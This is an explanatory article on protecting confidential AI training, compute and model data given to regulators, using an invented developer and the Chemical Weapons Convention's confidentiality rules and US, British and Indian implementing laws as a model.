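# Protecting proprietary AI model and compute data given to national and international authorities

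## What authorities ask AI developers for, and why it is secret

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep much of their information unpublished, including how they trained a model, how many chips and what data they used, and what the model did when testers probed it for dangerous abilities. Governments have begun to require some of this information because they cannot apply rules on advanced AI without it. The protection of proprietary AI data consists of the treaty rules, national laws and technical measures that govern this information after it leaves the company. It borrows heavily from older areas of regulation, especially chemicals and pesticides, where regulators have long held industrial secrets.

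Authorities need this data because of how legislators write the rules. A law may apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, or it may forbid the release of a model that scores above some level on a test of dangerous knowledge. Often only the developer knows how many operations the training took or how the model scored. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to document training methods and data sets, and Suarez and Haie, lawyers at Steptoe, point out that the enforcement powers in recent AI and data laws can extend to source code.

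### The path from the firm to a foreign state

Suppose an invented developer, Orrin Systems, has just finished a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, as defined by the relevant law. Its home state has joined a treaty whose members declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The treaty binds states and not companies, so the power to question Orrin comes from an implementing law, the national statute that turns the state's promise into duties for firms and officials. This law requires Orrin to report the run's total operations and allows a named public body, the national authority, to demand the records behind that figure. The national authority checks the figure and decides how much detail to include in the state's declaration to an international body. Staff there compare the declaration with those of other members and circulate some or all of it to the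 other member states, whose officials may pass it to a ministry or an intelligence service. States already share industrial data this way under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Orrin deals directly with only one of these recipients, the national authority. An Orrin employee who discloses the data breaks a contract with Orrin, and an official of the national authority who does so breaks a law passed in Orrin's own country. Staff of an international body answer to its staff rules, and officials of another state answer to that state's law, which Orrin may have no standing to invoke. Each transfer beyond the national authority, usually called an onward transfer, adds a copy and a new set of people who can read it.

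For frontier AI, the domestic part of the path exists, but the international part is mostly proposals. The most detailed proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), shows why a short declaration can require so much evidence. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the checking is the same for any rule, because inspectors must establish which models, data and code a developer actually used so that they can run tests on them. Orrin's declaration is one number, but proving it may lead inspectors back to the code, the data and the model itself. Baker and colleagues accept that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information.

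Some developers already disclose data by agreement, on better terms for themselves than a statute is likely to offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the independent evaluator METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, whereas a firm that files under an implementing law has only the control that the legislature gives it.

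### Who would want the data, and for how long

Figures for the total computation used in a training run go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a rival relying on a year-old figure would underestimate current spending by a factor of about four.

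Developers guard the total computation used in a training run. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and conceded that publishing this put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Anyone can measure how capable a released model is, so rivals who also know the computation used to train it can work out the developer's efficiency and infer how much of its position rests on better algorithms and how much on more chips. That comparison probably stays useful for longer than the raw total does.

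Details of a data centre's floor plan and power supply remain useful to a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service for as long as the building operates. The address is often no secret, since satellites can photograph a large site. Capacity figures are instead useful to rivals, and to chip suppliers and landlords, who could bargain harder if they knew how much a developer needed. But these figures go out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

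A model's architecture (how its parts are arranged) and training methods are worth most to other developers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such knowledge has no fixed expiry date and loses its value when rivals find the same thing or somebody publishes it. A record of failed experiments may stay valuable for several generations of models, because it saves a competitor from repeating the experiments.

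Some of this secrecy depends on what competitors do, so a regulator cannot infer from a firm's silence that disclosure would seriously harm the firm. Developers rarely share figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training and helps researchers forecast how capable the model will be. OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's figures in November 2026. A month later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind". In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also chose to publish figures on how it divides its computing power.

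Rivals could copy a developer's selection of datasets, and copyright holders could search the datasets for grounds to sue. Datasets stay sensitive for years because developers reuse data from one model to the next. Source code stays sensitive for about as long as the firm keeps building on it. It is useful to intruders as well as competitors, because they can use it to find weaknesses in the firm's systems.

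Safety test scores become less sensitive as the model ages, but the test questions stay sensitive for as long as evaluators reuse them. A record of the prompts that drew out dangerous answers is useful to anyone who wants such answers. The testing method can also be a secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes a hypothetical new and highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise, so even a summary would reveal it. An incident report is most dangerous before the developer has fixed the fault it describes. After that, it interests mostly litigants, journalists and customers.

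Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are the only item on the list that is itself the product. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without understanding how the developer made it. The weights' advantage over freely available models shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. By that measure, a thief who takes the newest weights gains a little over half a year. That is long enough to do a great deal of damage, and the thief can run the copy without the developer's safeguards or supervision.

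### When the law calls it a trade secret

Much of this material can qualify as a trade secret, a term with nearly the same meaning across the main trading economies. Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the intellectual-property treaty of the World Trade Organization, or WTO, sets three conditions:

- the information is secret, in that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
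- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The EU adopted these conditions almost word for word in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The US definition, in *Definitions* (2021) in the United States Code's chapter on trade secrets, also requires that the information have economic value because it is secret and that its owner take reasonable measures to keep it secret. It covers information in any form, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret*, adds that even facts an employee has memorised may qualify.

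The definition of a trade secret covers a lot in AI. Hattingh includes compute, system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work, and suggests that even the fact that a developer has reached a certain capability could be a trade secret. It is less clear that an incident report qualifies, because it may embarrass the firm without containing anything useful to a competitor. This is one reason laws on regulatory filings often protect confidential business information, a broader category that includes trade secrets as well as information such as prices and customers.

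The three conditions also explain why a filing can create legal as well as practical risks. Suppose Orrin hands its training methods to an official who is free to pass them on. Orrin would then struggle to argue that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret, and once the official has told the industry, they are no longer secret. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect its confidentiality loses the property right in it. The recipient's duty of secrecy therefore allows a firm to comply with a demand for data and still own the secret afterwards.

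Paragraph 3 of Article 39 of TRIPS requires states to protect test data that firms must submit, but only for medicines and farm chemicals that use new chemical entities, so it does not cover AI. AI developers have only the general rule in paragraph 2, under which they must be able to prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That wording applies more clearly to a competitor who steals secrets than to a regulator, so an implementing law has to specify the regulator's duties.

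### Four ways out

A statute, a court or a request under a public access law can oblige officials to release data they hold. The American pesticide statute that Monsanto challenged, as Congress amended it in 1978, allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to give health, safety and environmental data to qualified requesters even where that revealed trade secrets. Representatives of foreign and multinational pesticide companies could have the data only with the consent of the firm that had submitted it.

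In an insider leak, someone with permission to see the data, such as an official, contractor or inspector, passes it to someone without permission. The motive may be money, conviction or a new job with a competitor. Locks and encryption do little to stop such a person. An intruder, by contrast, must break in. Suarez and Haie say a firm's secrets could get out through cybersecurity breaches, human error or inadequate protection inside an authority. An intruder can target a weakly defended copy, and there may be many copies after the data has been passed on several times. The United States Code treats theft, bribery, electronic espionage and breach of a secrecy duty as "improper means", so the firm has a claim against the culprit, but winning it will not make the information secret again.

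Officials can also use data for a purpose other than the one for which they collected it, without disclosing it to anyone. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its test data. The agency could consult that data when it judged a later applicant's product, so the later applicant benefited from the research without seeing it. The U.S. Supreme Court saw little difference between the two kinds of loss, writing that "disclosure or use by others of the data would destroy that competitive edge". A law that forbids officials to disclose data but does not restrict how they use it would not prevent this.

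### One developer's file

Orrin's file with its national authority contains five items. The table marks each with the route that threatens it most.

| Item | Main threat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation used in training | Use for another purpose | Officials may use it as a yardstick for a rival's declaration, and their questions may reveal Orrin's efficiency |
| Plan of the main cluster, with chip numbers and next year's expansion | Use for another purpose | In a receiving state, the ministries for industry and defence both have reasons to want it |
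| Memo on training methods and failed experiments | Leak by an insider | A reader can remember the main ideas and take them to a new employer |
| Safety test report | Lawful publication | The public has its strongest claim to information about danger |
| Model weights | Theft by an intruder | Nobody can memorise them, but a copied file works at once |

These are judgements, and the one about the cluster plan is the least certain, since an intruder would want it too. The items are also less separate than the table suggests. Suarez and Haie warn that documents which are harmless singly can reveal a firm's technology in combination. In Orrin's case, even if the authority agrees to withhold the computation total, anyone who obtains the cluster plan and the test report can make a good estimate of it. The plan lists 50,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and dates in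 the report imply that training lasted sixty days, or about 5.2 million seconds. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their capacity, a common sort of assumption, the total is 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million, or slightly more than 10²⁶ operations.

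## How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects industrial secrets

Chemical companies faced Orrin's problem a generation earlier. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons whose ingredients are also used to make pesticides, plastics and dyes, so inspectors have to look inside ordinary factories to check that nobody diverts these chemicals. The inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit plants even when the owners are under no suspicion. The rules on what they may learn, and whom they may tell, are probably the closest thing to a working model for a treaty on AI.

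### What industry and governments feared

Earlier arms control agreements had mostly kept foreign inspectors away from production. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) recounts that the United States refused closer inspection of missile factories under its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, and that France and Britain would not accept monitoring of arms production under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Nuclear inspectors entered civilian plants, but they kept account of only three elements, whose radioactivity made them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would have to use sophisticated equipment to look for a very large number of compounds. Greco, writing in the middle of the negotiations, thought the new treaty could carry a higher risk of losing confidential information than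 any earlier arms control agreement.

The chemical industry feared that the treaty would expose its confidential business information. Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle, met the negotiators regularly and pressed for safeguards. They wanted each plant to have an agreement setting in advance how secret its information was. Greco thought these agreements would be too costly, and Sweden argued that without them the inspectorate would not need to store detailed information about the plants. CEFIC, the European industry federation, wanted to limit one proposed kind of inspection to the treaty's most dangerous chemicals, partly so that inspectors would learn less.

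Governments feared for their military sites, mainly because of what became the challenge inspection, which lets one member demand an inspection on another's territory. Some developing countries resisted, and officials in Washington had begun to want a limited right to refuse inspections. Britain tested inspections at four of its own military sites and concluded that they could be effective even where it stored nuclear weapons. Negotiators responded to the resistance with managed access, which allows agreed limits on an inspection, such as covered equipment or restricted rooms, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. In 1989, France had proposed a separate annex for the confidentiality rules, and the other negotiators agreed.

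### The rules of the Annex

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) begins by limiting the data that the OPCW may require to the minimum it needs to do its work on time. The OPCW must also specify as precisely as possible what a state has to provide. Inspectors at a plant may likewise ask only for what their mandate requires, and they may not record things they learn by chance that are unrelated to the treaty.

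The state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential and does not have to prove that disclosure would do harm. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, can also treat an item as confidential when the state has not asked for this. Companies have no such power, so a firm that wants protection has to persuade its own government to claim it. Greco noticed that the draft gave no role to the firms whose plants would be open to inspection, and the final Annex gives them none either.

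Within the OPCW, staff get access to confidential information on a need-to-know basis. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs, if any. Under the OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017), which the member states adopted in 1997 and have since revised, nobody gains access by rank alone, and the OPCW must record each time a member of staff consults a confidential file.

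Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one plant may stay under lock and key at that plant rather than enter the OPCW's files. The OPCW must, as far as possible, keep the data it holds in a form that hides which plant they describe, and the policy prescribes a system of codes for this.

Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions", with no time limit. An inspector who left six years ago therefore still has a duty of secrecy, but the signed agreement has expired. The expiry matters because the OPCW policy treats the agreement as something a prosecutor or claimant might use in court.

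The OPCW must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. The Annex does not mention a veto at this point, but the notice gives the government time to object, for example because the employee has close ties to a competitor of one of its companies.

### Three classes of secret

The OPCW policy divides confidential information into three classes according to the harm that unauthorised disclosure would do to the Convention or to the interests of a state, company, public body or citizen.

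| Class | Damage test | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Disclosure would be prejudicial | Routine letters between states and OPCW staff; general reports on verification |
| OPCW Protected | Disclosure may cause substantial damage | Unpublished information on production processes; inspection reports; agreements on how to inspect a plant |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams; site plans; chemical samples; lists of customers |

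The policy does not define the difference between "substantial" and "serious" damage, and in practice the state supplying the information decides which applies. Each state chooses the class of its own declarations about its chemical industry, so these declarations appear among the examples for all three classes.

Nobody may change or remove an item's classification without the written consent of the state that supplied it. Other states that have received the item, and senior OPCW officials who use it, can request a change if they have a clear operational need. When OPCW staff write a document, the author proposes a classification and the Director-General or a delegate decides. If the document refers to a particular state, that state must consent in writing before the document loses its protection.

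A document's classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied it sets an end date. Even a declassified document needs separate approval before it can be made public. In 2024 the OPCW added a label, "OPCW Official", for all its unclassified material, according to *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* by Melono (2024), then the organisation's Deputy Director-General.

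The OPCW policy also addresses the problem in Orrin's file, where a reader could work out the secret computation total from a chip count and some dates. When staff compile a report from several documents, they must give it at least the highest classification among them, and a higher one if the combination is more sensitive than its parts. This protects the compiled report but doesn't stop a reader who has the separate documents from combining the information in them.

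### A process flow diagram during an inspection

A process flow diagram shows how materials move from one vessel to the next in a plant, and often the conditions at each stage. A competitor could save years of work by studying it. An inspector can use it to see whether the equipment fits the product the plant has declared, such as a pesticide made from a chemical on the Convention's lists.

Before the inspection, the OPCW and the host government may have concluded a facility agreement that specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may consult and where confidential papers are kept. Under OPCW policy, the inspectors, the government and the plant's representatives then discuss how much each member of the inspection team may see.

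During the inspection, the company takes the diagram out of a locked cabinet and the inspectors read it on site. Because the diagram stays in the building, the staff in The Hague never classify it, but the inspectors must protect it at least as well as Highly Protected material. If part of the diagram shows a production line unrelated to the Convention, the government can point this out and propose covering that part. An inspector who sees it anyway must not write it down or pass it on, even to the rest of the team.

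The government decides how secret the diagram is. But if the inspectors maintain after full consultation that a detail bears on compliance, the government cannot object to its inclusion in their preliminary findings. Without this rule, a state that was cheating could keep evidence out of the findings by calling it a trade secret.

The team may not leave with any information that the government regards as confidential unless the government has received a copy or consents. The policy applies this rule to objects as well as papers, since dust on a sleeve can reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments more thoroughly or leave behind a detachable part that holds data. If these measures aren't enough, the whole instrument stays at the plant.

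The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW can rework it into a less sensitive form before other states see it. Those states might learn that the equipment matched the declaration without learning how the plant makes its pesticide. If the government lets a copy of the diagram go to The Hague, each reader there needs written authorisation. Anyone copying it normally needs a senior colleague's recorded consent, and each copy gets a number.

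### What happens after a breach

The procedure in the OPCW policy runs as follows:

1. The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is sufficient indication of a violation or if a member state alleges a breach. A company cannot trigger the duty by complaining, so it has to go through its government. The first task is to establish whether there is a case to answer.
2. If there is, the Director-General can take interim measures against a suspected employee, such as removing some duties, cutting off access to information or withholding pay. In a serious case this can mean suspension.
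3. The Director-General then reports in two versions. The people and states directly involved receive the full one, and any member state may ask for another without the confidential details. The report assesses whether the breach was deliberate, how much damage it did and whether anyone profited.
4. Serving staff face discipline under the staff rules. For former staff the sanctions are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial entitlements such as money from its provident fund.
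5. After a serious breach the Director-General may waive the person's immunity from national courts, provided that the investigation has established individual responsibility and that the breach has caused damage. A prosecutor then needs a national law that makes the disclosure an offence.
6. A dispute that remains can go to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity.

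The OPCW used the investigation procedure after an internal assessment of two cylinders found at Douma in Syria appeared on a website in May 2019. The Director-General opened the investigation that July and put a deputy in charge, with two outside investigators to help (Melono, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, 2020). The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* came out in February 2020, and Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* mentioned possible legal action against the two individuals concerned. The case shows that the procedure can produce a finding about staff within about seven months. It is limited evidence of how the procedure works for industrial data, because the document was part of a political dispute over a chemical attack and did not come from a company.

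The Confidentiality Commission, by contrast, appears never to have decided a case. The OPCW (2016) reported that members had "yet to be called upon" since the Commission was created in 1997. The OPCW (2018) described a simulated exercise and said members were ready to act "if called upon". Melono used the same phrase in 2024, when members were again practising on an invented dispute. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists rules, early meeting reports and a resignation, but no decisions. Hearings are private, but the Commission probably hasn't decided cases in secret, because it has to tell the member states each year how many disputes it has resolved.

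The Confidentiality Commission may have received no cases because states had no serious dispute over industrial secrets, or because they saw little point in bringing one. The Commission begins with mediation and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Under the OPCW policy, it can give a binding decision when two states in dispute have both agreed to one, but there is no equivalent provision for a state's dispute with the OPCW itself. Companies cannot bring a case. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) allowed only states, the Director-General and the conference of member states to start proceedings. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that no company has lost anything.

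### Protection against rival members

An outsider would have trouble obtaining a declaration. Under guidance from the OPCW (2008), a diplomat delivering a confidential document makes an appointment, brings it by hand to a particular room and shows an identity card to two staff members. The OPCW asks states not to send such documents by email, post or courier.

A member state can obtain other members' declarations much more easily, because the Annex requires the OPCW to share them routinely with all members. The OPCW policy describes this as an "unquestionable need to know". The supplying state cannot prevent this by choosing a higher class, since even Highly Protected declarations go to every member. The class only determines how carefully recipients must store a declaration.

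A draft from the negotiations instead classified information by who could receive it. Greco lists its four categories: information for the public, for member states, for the inspectorate alone, and information that must not leave the plant. A company could have seen from the label where its data would go. The company already knows how much harm a disclosure would do, which is what the present labels indicate.

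There is a good argument for circulating declarations, because states that have given up a weapon want to check for themselves that others have too. If only the OPCW's staff saw the declarations, every member would have to trust the staff's account. Greco also cited nuclear inspection as a warning. Breaches of secrecy there had been few, and by 1991 the main complaint was that inspectors disclosed too little.

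Members may use the information they receive only in connection with their rights and duties under the Convention. This formally bars them from giving a state-owned chemical company a rival's declaration, but the rule is hard to enforce. The Director-General can ask a government how it handles OPCW information and who has seen it, but the policy gives OPCW inspectors no power to search a ministry's files. If an official reads a declaration and gives useful advice to a domestic manufacturer, there is no obvious way for anyone to find out.

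Open breaches of confidentiality are easier to detect than hidden ones, but they are still hard to punish. According to *Denying the Obvious*, a post on the blog Al-Bab, Russia secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on samples from the Skripal poisoning, and its foreign minister quoted from it at a news conference. The OPCW's Director-General later appeared to criticise this when addressing the organisation's executive council. When a state is responsible for a breach, the procedure relies on that same state to assist the investigation and take legal action at home.

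Chemical companies' secrets are protected from rival member states mainly because the declarations contain so little. The OPCW acknowledges in its policy that inspections expose it to information "often of a more sensitive nature" than what states submit. A diagram shown to inspectors, for example, stays in its cabinet rather than being circulated. The challenge inspection is an exception, because the state that demanded it may send an observer. If the host government admits the observer, a representative of a possibly hostile state may see confidential information on the site. The observer's government is then responsible for preventing and punishing any leak.

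### No liability for the organisation

Paragraph 22 of the Annex frees the OPCW from liability for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. The 1991 draft already contained a version of this rule. Preparations for the treaty's entry into force addressed compensation but did not settle it. The *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, recorded that nobody had made a further proposal and recommended more study. The 2017 version of the policy still prescribes no compensation and leaves the matter to national measures or separate agreements between states and the OPCW.

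The rule probably exists because member states fund the OPCW. Damages for a leak would come partly from the state whose company had suffered it, and a single large award could cripple inspections. But that concern would justify capping liability or setting up a compensation fund, and paragraph 22 does neither. If an inspector sold the pesticide maker's process to a competitor, the company could not recover its loss from the OPCW or take the case to the Commission. It might be able to sue the inspector, but only if the Director-General waived immunity and the inspector had the assets to pay damages. Otherwise, any remedy would depend on its own country's implementing law.

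The weakness also gives the OPCW less financial reason to prevent leaks, because it does not pay for the damage they cause. It does have other reasons to be careful. It needs governments to keep admitting inspectors, and the Director-General must report to the members every year on how the secrecy rules are working. But these pressures come from states, which may care less about a leaked industrial process than the company that owns it.

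### What would carry over to AI

Several of the chemical rules would suit Orrin's file with little change. Orrin's government could set each document's confidentiality level, and an AI inspectorate could limit its staff to what their tasks required and record each access. With thirty days' notice, Orrin could object through its government if an official due to read its memo on training methods had recently worked for a rival. The memo could stay in a locked room at Orrin, like the flow diagram, though officials who read it would still remember what they learned. Five years of secrecy after an inspector leaves the job would outlast the value of most capacity figures, but might be too short for the plan of a data centre that runs for longer.

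Replacing a facility's name with a code number would conceal less in AI than in the chemical industry, which has a great many plants. Few companies train frontier models, so a declaration of a very large training run in a particular country may narrow the possibilities to one or two companies.

Routine circulation to all members would be a more serious problem. A chemical declaration can leave out the recipe, but Orrin's declaration consists of the total computation used in training, which is itself a secret because rivals could use it to work out Orrin's efficiency. An AI treaty that copied the OPCW Annex would send such figures, marked for careful handling, to the governments of Orrin's foreign competitors. It would be safer to circulate only the fact that a run had crossed the threshold and leave the exact total with the national authority.

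Managed access would also work less well at an AI developer than at a chemical plant, where the company's secrets are often irrelevant to what inspectors need to check. A pesticide maker can cover a control panel and still show that the plant makes no nerve agent. At an AI developer, inspectors often need to see the secrets themselves. If the rule concerns how Orrin trained a model, they need to examine the training code, which is what Orrin most wants to cover. The duty to collect only the minimum would still apply, but the minimum could include the code, the data and the model, as Baker and colleagues' account of verification implies.

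The rules are least suited to model weights, because someone who copies weights has the finished product, while someone who steals a flow diagram still has to build a plant, find the raw materials and hire people who can run it. Much of the OPCW system for its highest class of information, including numbered copies, access records and sanctions, helps to trace a leak and punish whoever caused it. These measures may deter an employee from leaking weights, but they can't reverse a leak.

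The closest chemical equivalent to model weights is a sample, because it is a piece of the product and a laboratory could analyse it for more than the inspectors asked. The OPCW handles this risk by binding laboratories to secrecy, accounting for each sample and having the remains destroyed or returned. The accounting works because a sample is a fixed quantity of material, so the records would show if some were missing. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a laboratory that returned Orrin's weights could not prove that it had kept nothing.

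Model weights therefore need the category that negotiators drafted in 1991 for information that must not leave the premises. Under the current chemical rules, keeping papers at the plant is optional, and a government can agree to let them leave. Keeping weights on site would have to be mandatory for both the inspectors and the government. Making the inspectorate liable would not be enough, because an international body on an ordinary budget could not pay for the loss of a frontier model.

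## Secrecy duties, penalties and compensation in national implementing laws

The secrecy rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are promises between governments. Article VII requires each member state to "adopt the necessary measures to implement its obligations", and until it does, what a firm can do depends on the country's legal system. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) explain in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* that treaties enter domestic law automatically in monist countries, while dualist countries generally need a statute first.

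Even in a monist country, a treaty like this one would give Orrin little protection. The Confidentiality Annex sets duties for governments and the OPCW's Director-General, but it doesn't create a crime, fix a prison term or name a court that could award damages. Paragraph 22 also rules out a claim against the OPCW. Orrin needs a statute in its own country that binds the officials who hold its data and gives it someone to sue.

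### What the American Act protects

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, and it is now a chapter of the U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The Act protects "United States confidential business information", meaning trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from an American firm or through an inspection on American soil. The definition's examples include chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods, sales, and any figure that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses. That last example is the closest item in the Act to Orrin's computation total. If an AI law had a similar list, Orrin would not have to argue over whether each number in its file counts as confidential.

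The Act also limits what inspectors can see. Under the U.S. Code, they may not see financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it. A firm can help prepare the agreement that governs inspections of its plant, and the agreement must list the computers and records that are off limits. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors at most sites, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably so that a weapons inspection does not become a search for other offences.

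### When officials may disclose, and what happens if they leak

The government may not release confidential business information in answer to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the American public access law. But the confidentiality section of the U.S. Code orders several other disclosures:

- to the OPCW and other member states, as the Convention provides;
- to a congressional committee with jurisdiction, if its chair or senior minority member asks in writing;
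- to other federal agencies, for enforcing this law "or any other law";
- in legal proceedings where the information is relevant, with as much confidentiality as is practicable.

Disclosure to other agencies undoes part of the protection that applies during inspections, because an environmental official who cannot accompany the inspectors through the plant can still receive their findings.

The government must also disclose any information it decides is in the national interest to disclose. A 1999 executive order gives that decision to the State Department, the American national authority, working with other departments. The firm normally receives 30 days' notice, may object and is entitled to a hearing. At least ten days before disclosure, the government must tell the firm whether it has accepted the objection. The section provides no appeal, so a firm that loses may have only those ten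 days to get a court to intervene under some other law. The government gives no notice where national security or law enforcement needs forbid it.

The notice requirement covers only disclosures in the national interest. If an AI law used the same wording, Orrin would get a month's warning before its own government published the training report, but no warning before the government sent the report to the states where Orrin's competitors are based.

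An official who wilfully discloses protected information, knowing that the law prohibits it, faces up to five years in prison, a fine and forfeiture of property. The offence also covers former officials, however long ago they left. It applies to OPCW staff if the OPCW waives their immunity.

The offence has several gaps that would matter for AI. It covers officers and employees of the United States but does not mention contractors, and an AI authority would probably hire outside experts to read training code. It punishes disclosing a secret but not using it, so an official who memorised a method and later applied it at a new employer might escape punishment. The drafting is also loose, because the crime concerns information whose disclosure an earlier subsection prohibits, and that subsection mentions only releases under the Freedom of Information Act. A court would probably reject this defence,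 because the offence covers disclosure "in any manner", but a plainly worded duty of secrecy would avoid the argument.

### Who pays for a leak

The Act makes the US government liable for harm caused by OPCW inspectors. If an inspector takes a firm's property without compensation, the law treats this as an act of the United States for a public purpose, and the firm can claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The firm can also sue the government in an ordinary federal court for torts (civil wrongs) by inspectors or American officials. In both kinds of case, the government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that usually protects a state from being sued without its consent.

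A claim for the taking of property goes through these steps:

1. The firm notifies the national authority at least a year before filing the claim.
2. During that year, the authority uses diplomacy and any other remedy it thinks appropriate to obtain redress.
3. In court, the firm has to show a plausible case that OPCW staff divulged or took its proprietary information without authorisation. If it succeeds, the government must disprove the claim.
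4. In deciding whether the firm has shown this, the court considers, among other things, how valuable and how available the information was, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

The shift in the burden of proof helps firms a good deal, because a leak may leave no trace except a rival's sudden improvement. Such evidence would be weaker in AI, where several developers often work on the same idea and a rival may have found the method independently. The burden-of-proof wording refers only to OPCW staff, although the court can also hear claims about American officials.

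After paying compensation, the government tries to recover the money. The Attorney General may sue the inspector's own country if it directed the inspector and refuses to reimburse the United States. The inspector and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak face at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on American bank loans. A foreign government that encouraged the leak faces at least five years without American arms, aid or bank credit, and its airlines lose their landing rights. The United States may lift the sanctions early if it receives full compensation, and the President may waive sanctions against a country on national security grounds. Leakers, their spouses and their minor children may not enter the United States. American firms can also sue foreign companies that received or used the stolen information.

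Further pressure comes from conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached when it consented to the Convention, before the Act was passed. These conditions bind the President. One applies if an OPCW employee wilfully leaks an American firm's information and causes a loss. The Director-General then has 270 days from the President's report to Congress to waive the employee's immunity. If the immunity is not waived by then, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution until it is waived or the matter is settled to the injured firm's satisfaction. The Senate capped the contribution at $25 million a year, subject to later adjustment for inflation, so the United States could initially withhold at most $12.5 million a year.

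These rules largely close the gap that paragraph 22 leaves. The US government compensates the firm with public money and then pursues whoever was responsible. Other countries could copy the compensation more easily than the means of recovery, because few of them can put enough pressure on a foreign government by closing their airports and banks to it. A small state that hosted a frontier developer might have to bear the loss itself, so its parliament could reasonably hesitate to promise compensation.

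### The ban on sending samples abroad

The Senate also required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States under the Convention would go to a laboratory abroad. The President certified this to Congress in 1997, and the 1998 Act made it law. The ban protects firms, but according to Smithson's essay *Still Rudderless*, published two years after the Convention took effect, the chemical industry had not asked for measures to reduce the monitoring of its plants.

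This weakens verification. Smithson argued that samples can provide the strongest evidence of a secret weapons programme and that off-site analysis may be crucial, because the inspectors' portable equipment was limited and its database of chemicals incomplete. A full laboratory can work out the structure of a compound missing from the database. American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the OPCW. Smithson thought this unlikely to work, because the laboratory had no OPCW accreditation, member states would have to approve it as equipment, and other governments would doubt an American analysis of an American sample.

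The greater danger was that other states would copy the ban. Smithson reported that two had already told the OPCW's Director-General they would. India's Act of 2000 contains the same ban, according to the text on the legal website Tilak Marg. A government with something to hide can now cite two large democracies as precedent when it refuses to let a sample leave the country.

American regulations protect the firm better, by limiting what the laboratory may test for without dictating where it must be. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' section *Samples* (2021), analysts may check only for undeclared chemicals on the Convention's lists, unless they agree otherwise after consulting the plant. An AI law would still need to keep model weights in the host country. Foreign inspectors would then have to test the model on machines controlled by that country, which raises Smithson's objection about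 trust.

### The British and Indian Acts

Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* deals with secrecy in a single section. It covers any information obtained under the Act or the Convention that relates to a particular business, even if the information is not confidential. Anyone who discloses it without permission, including a contractor, commits an offence.

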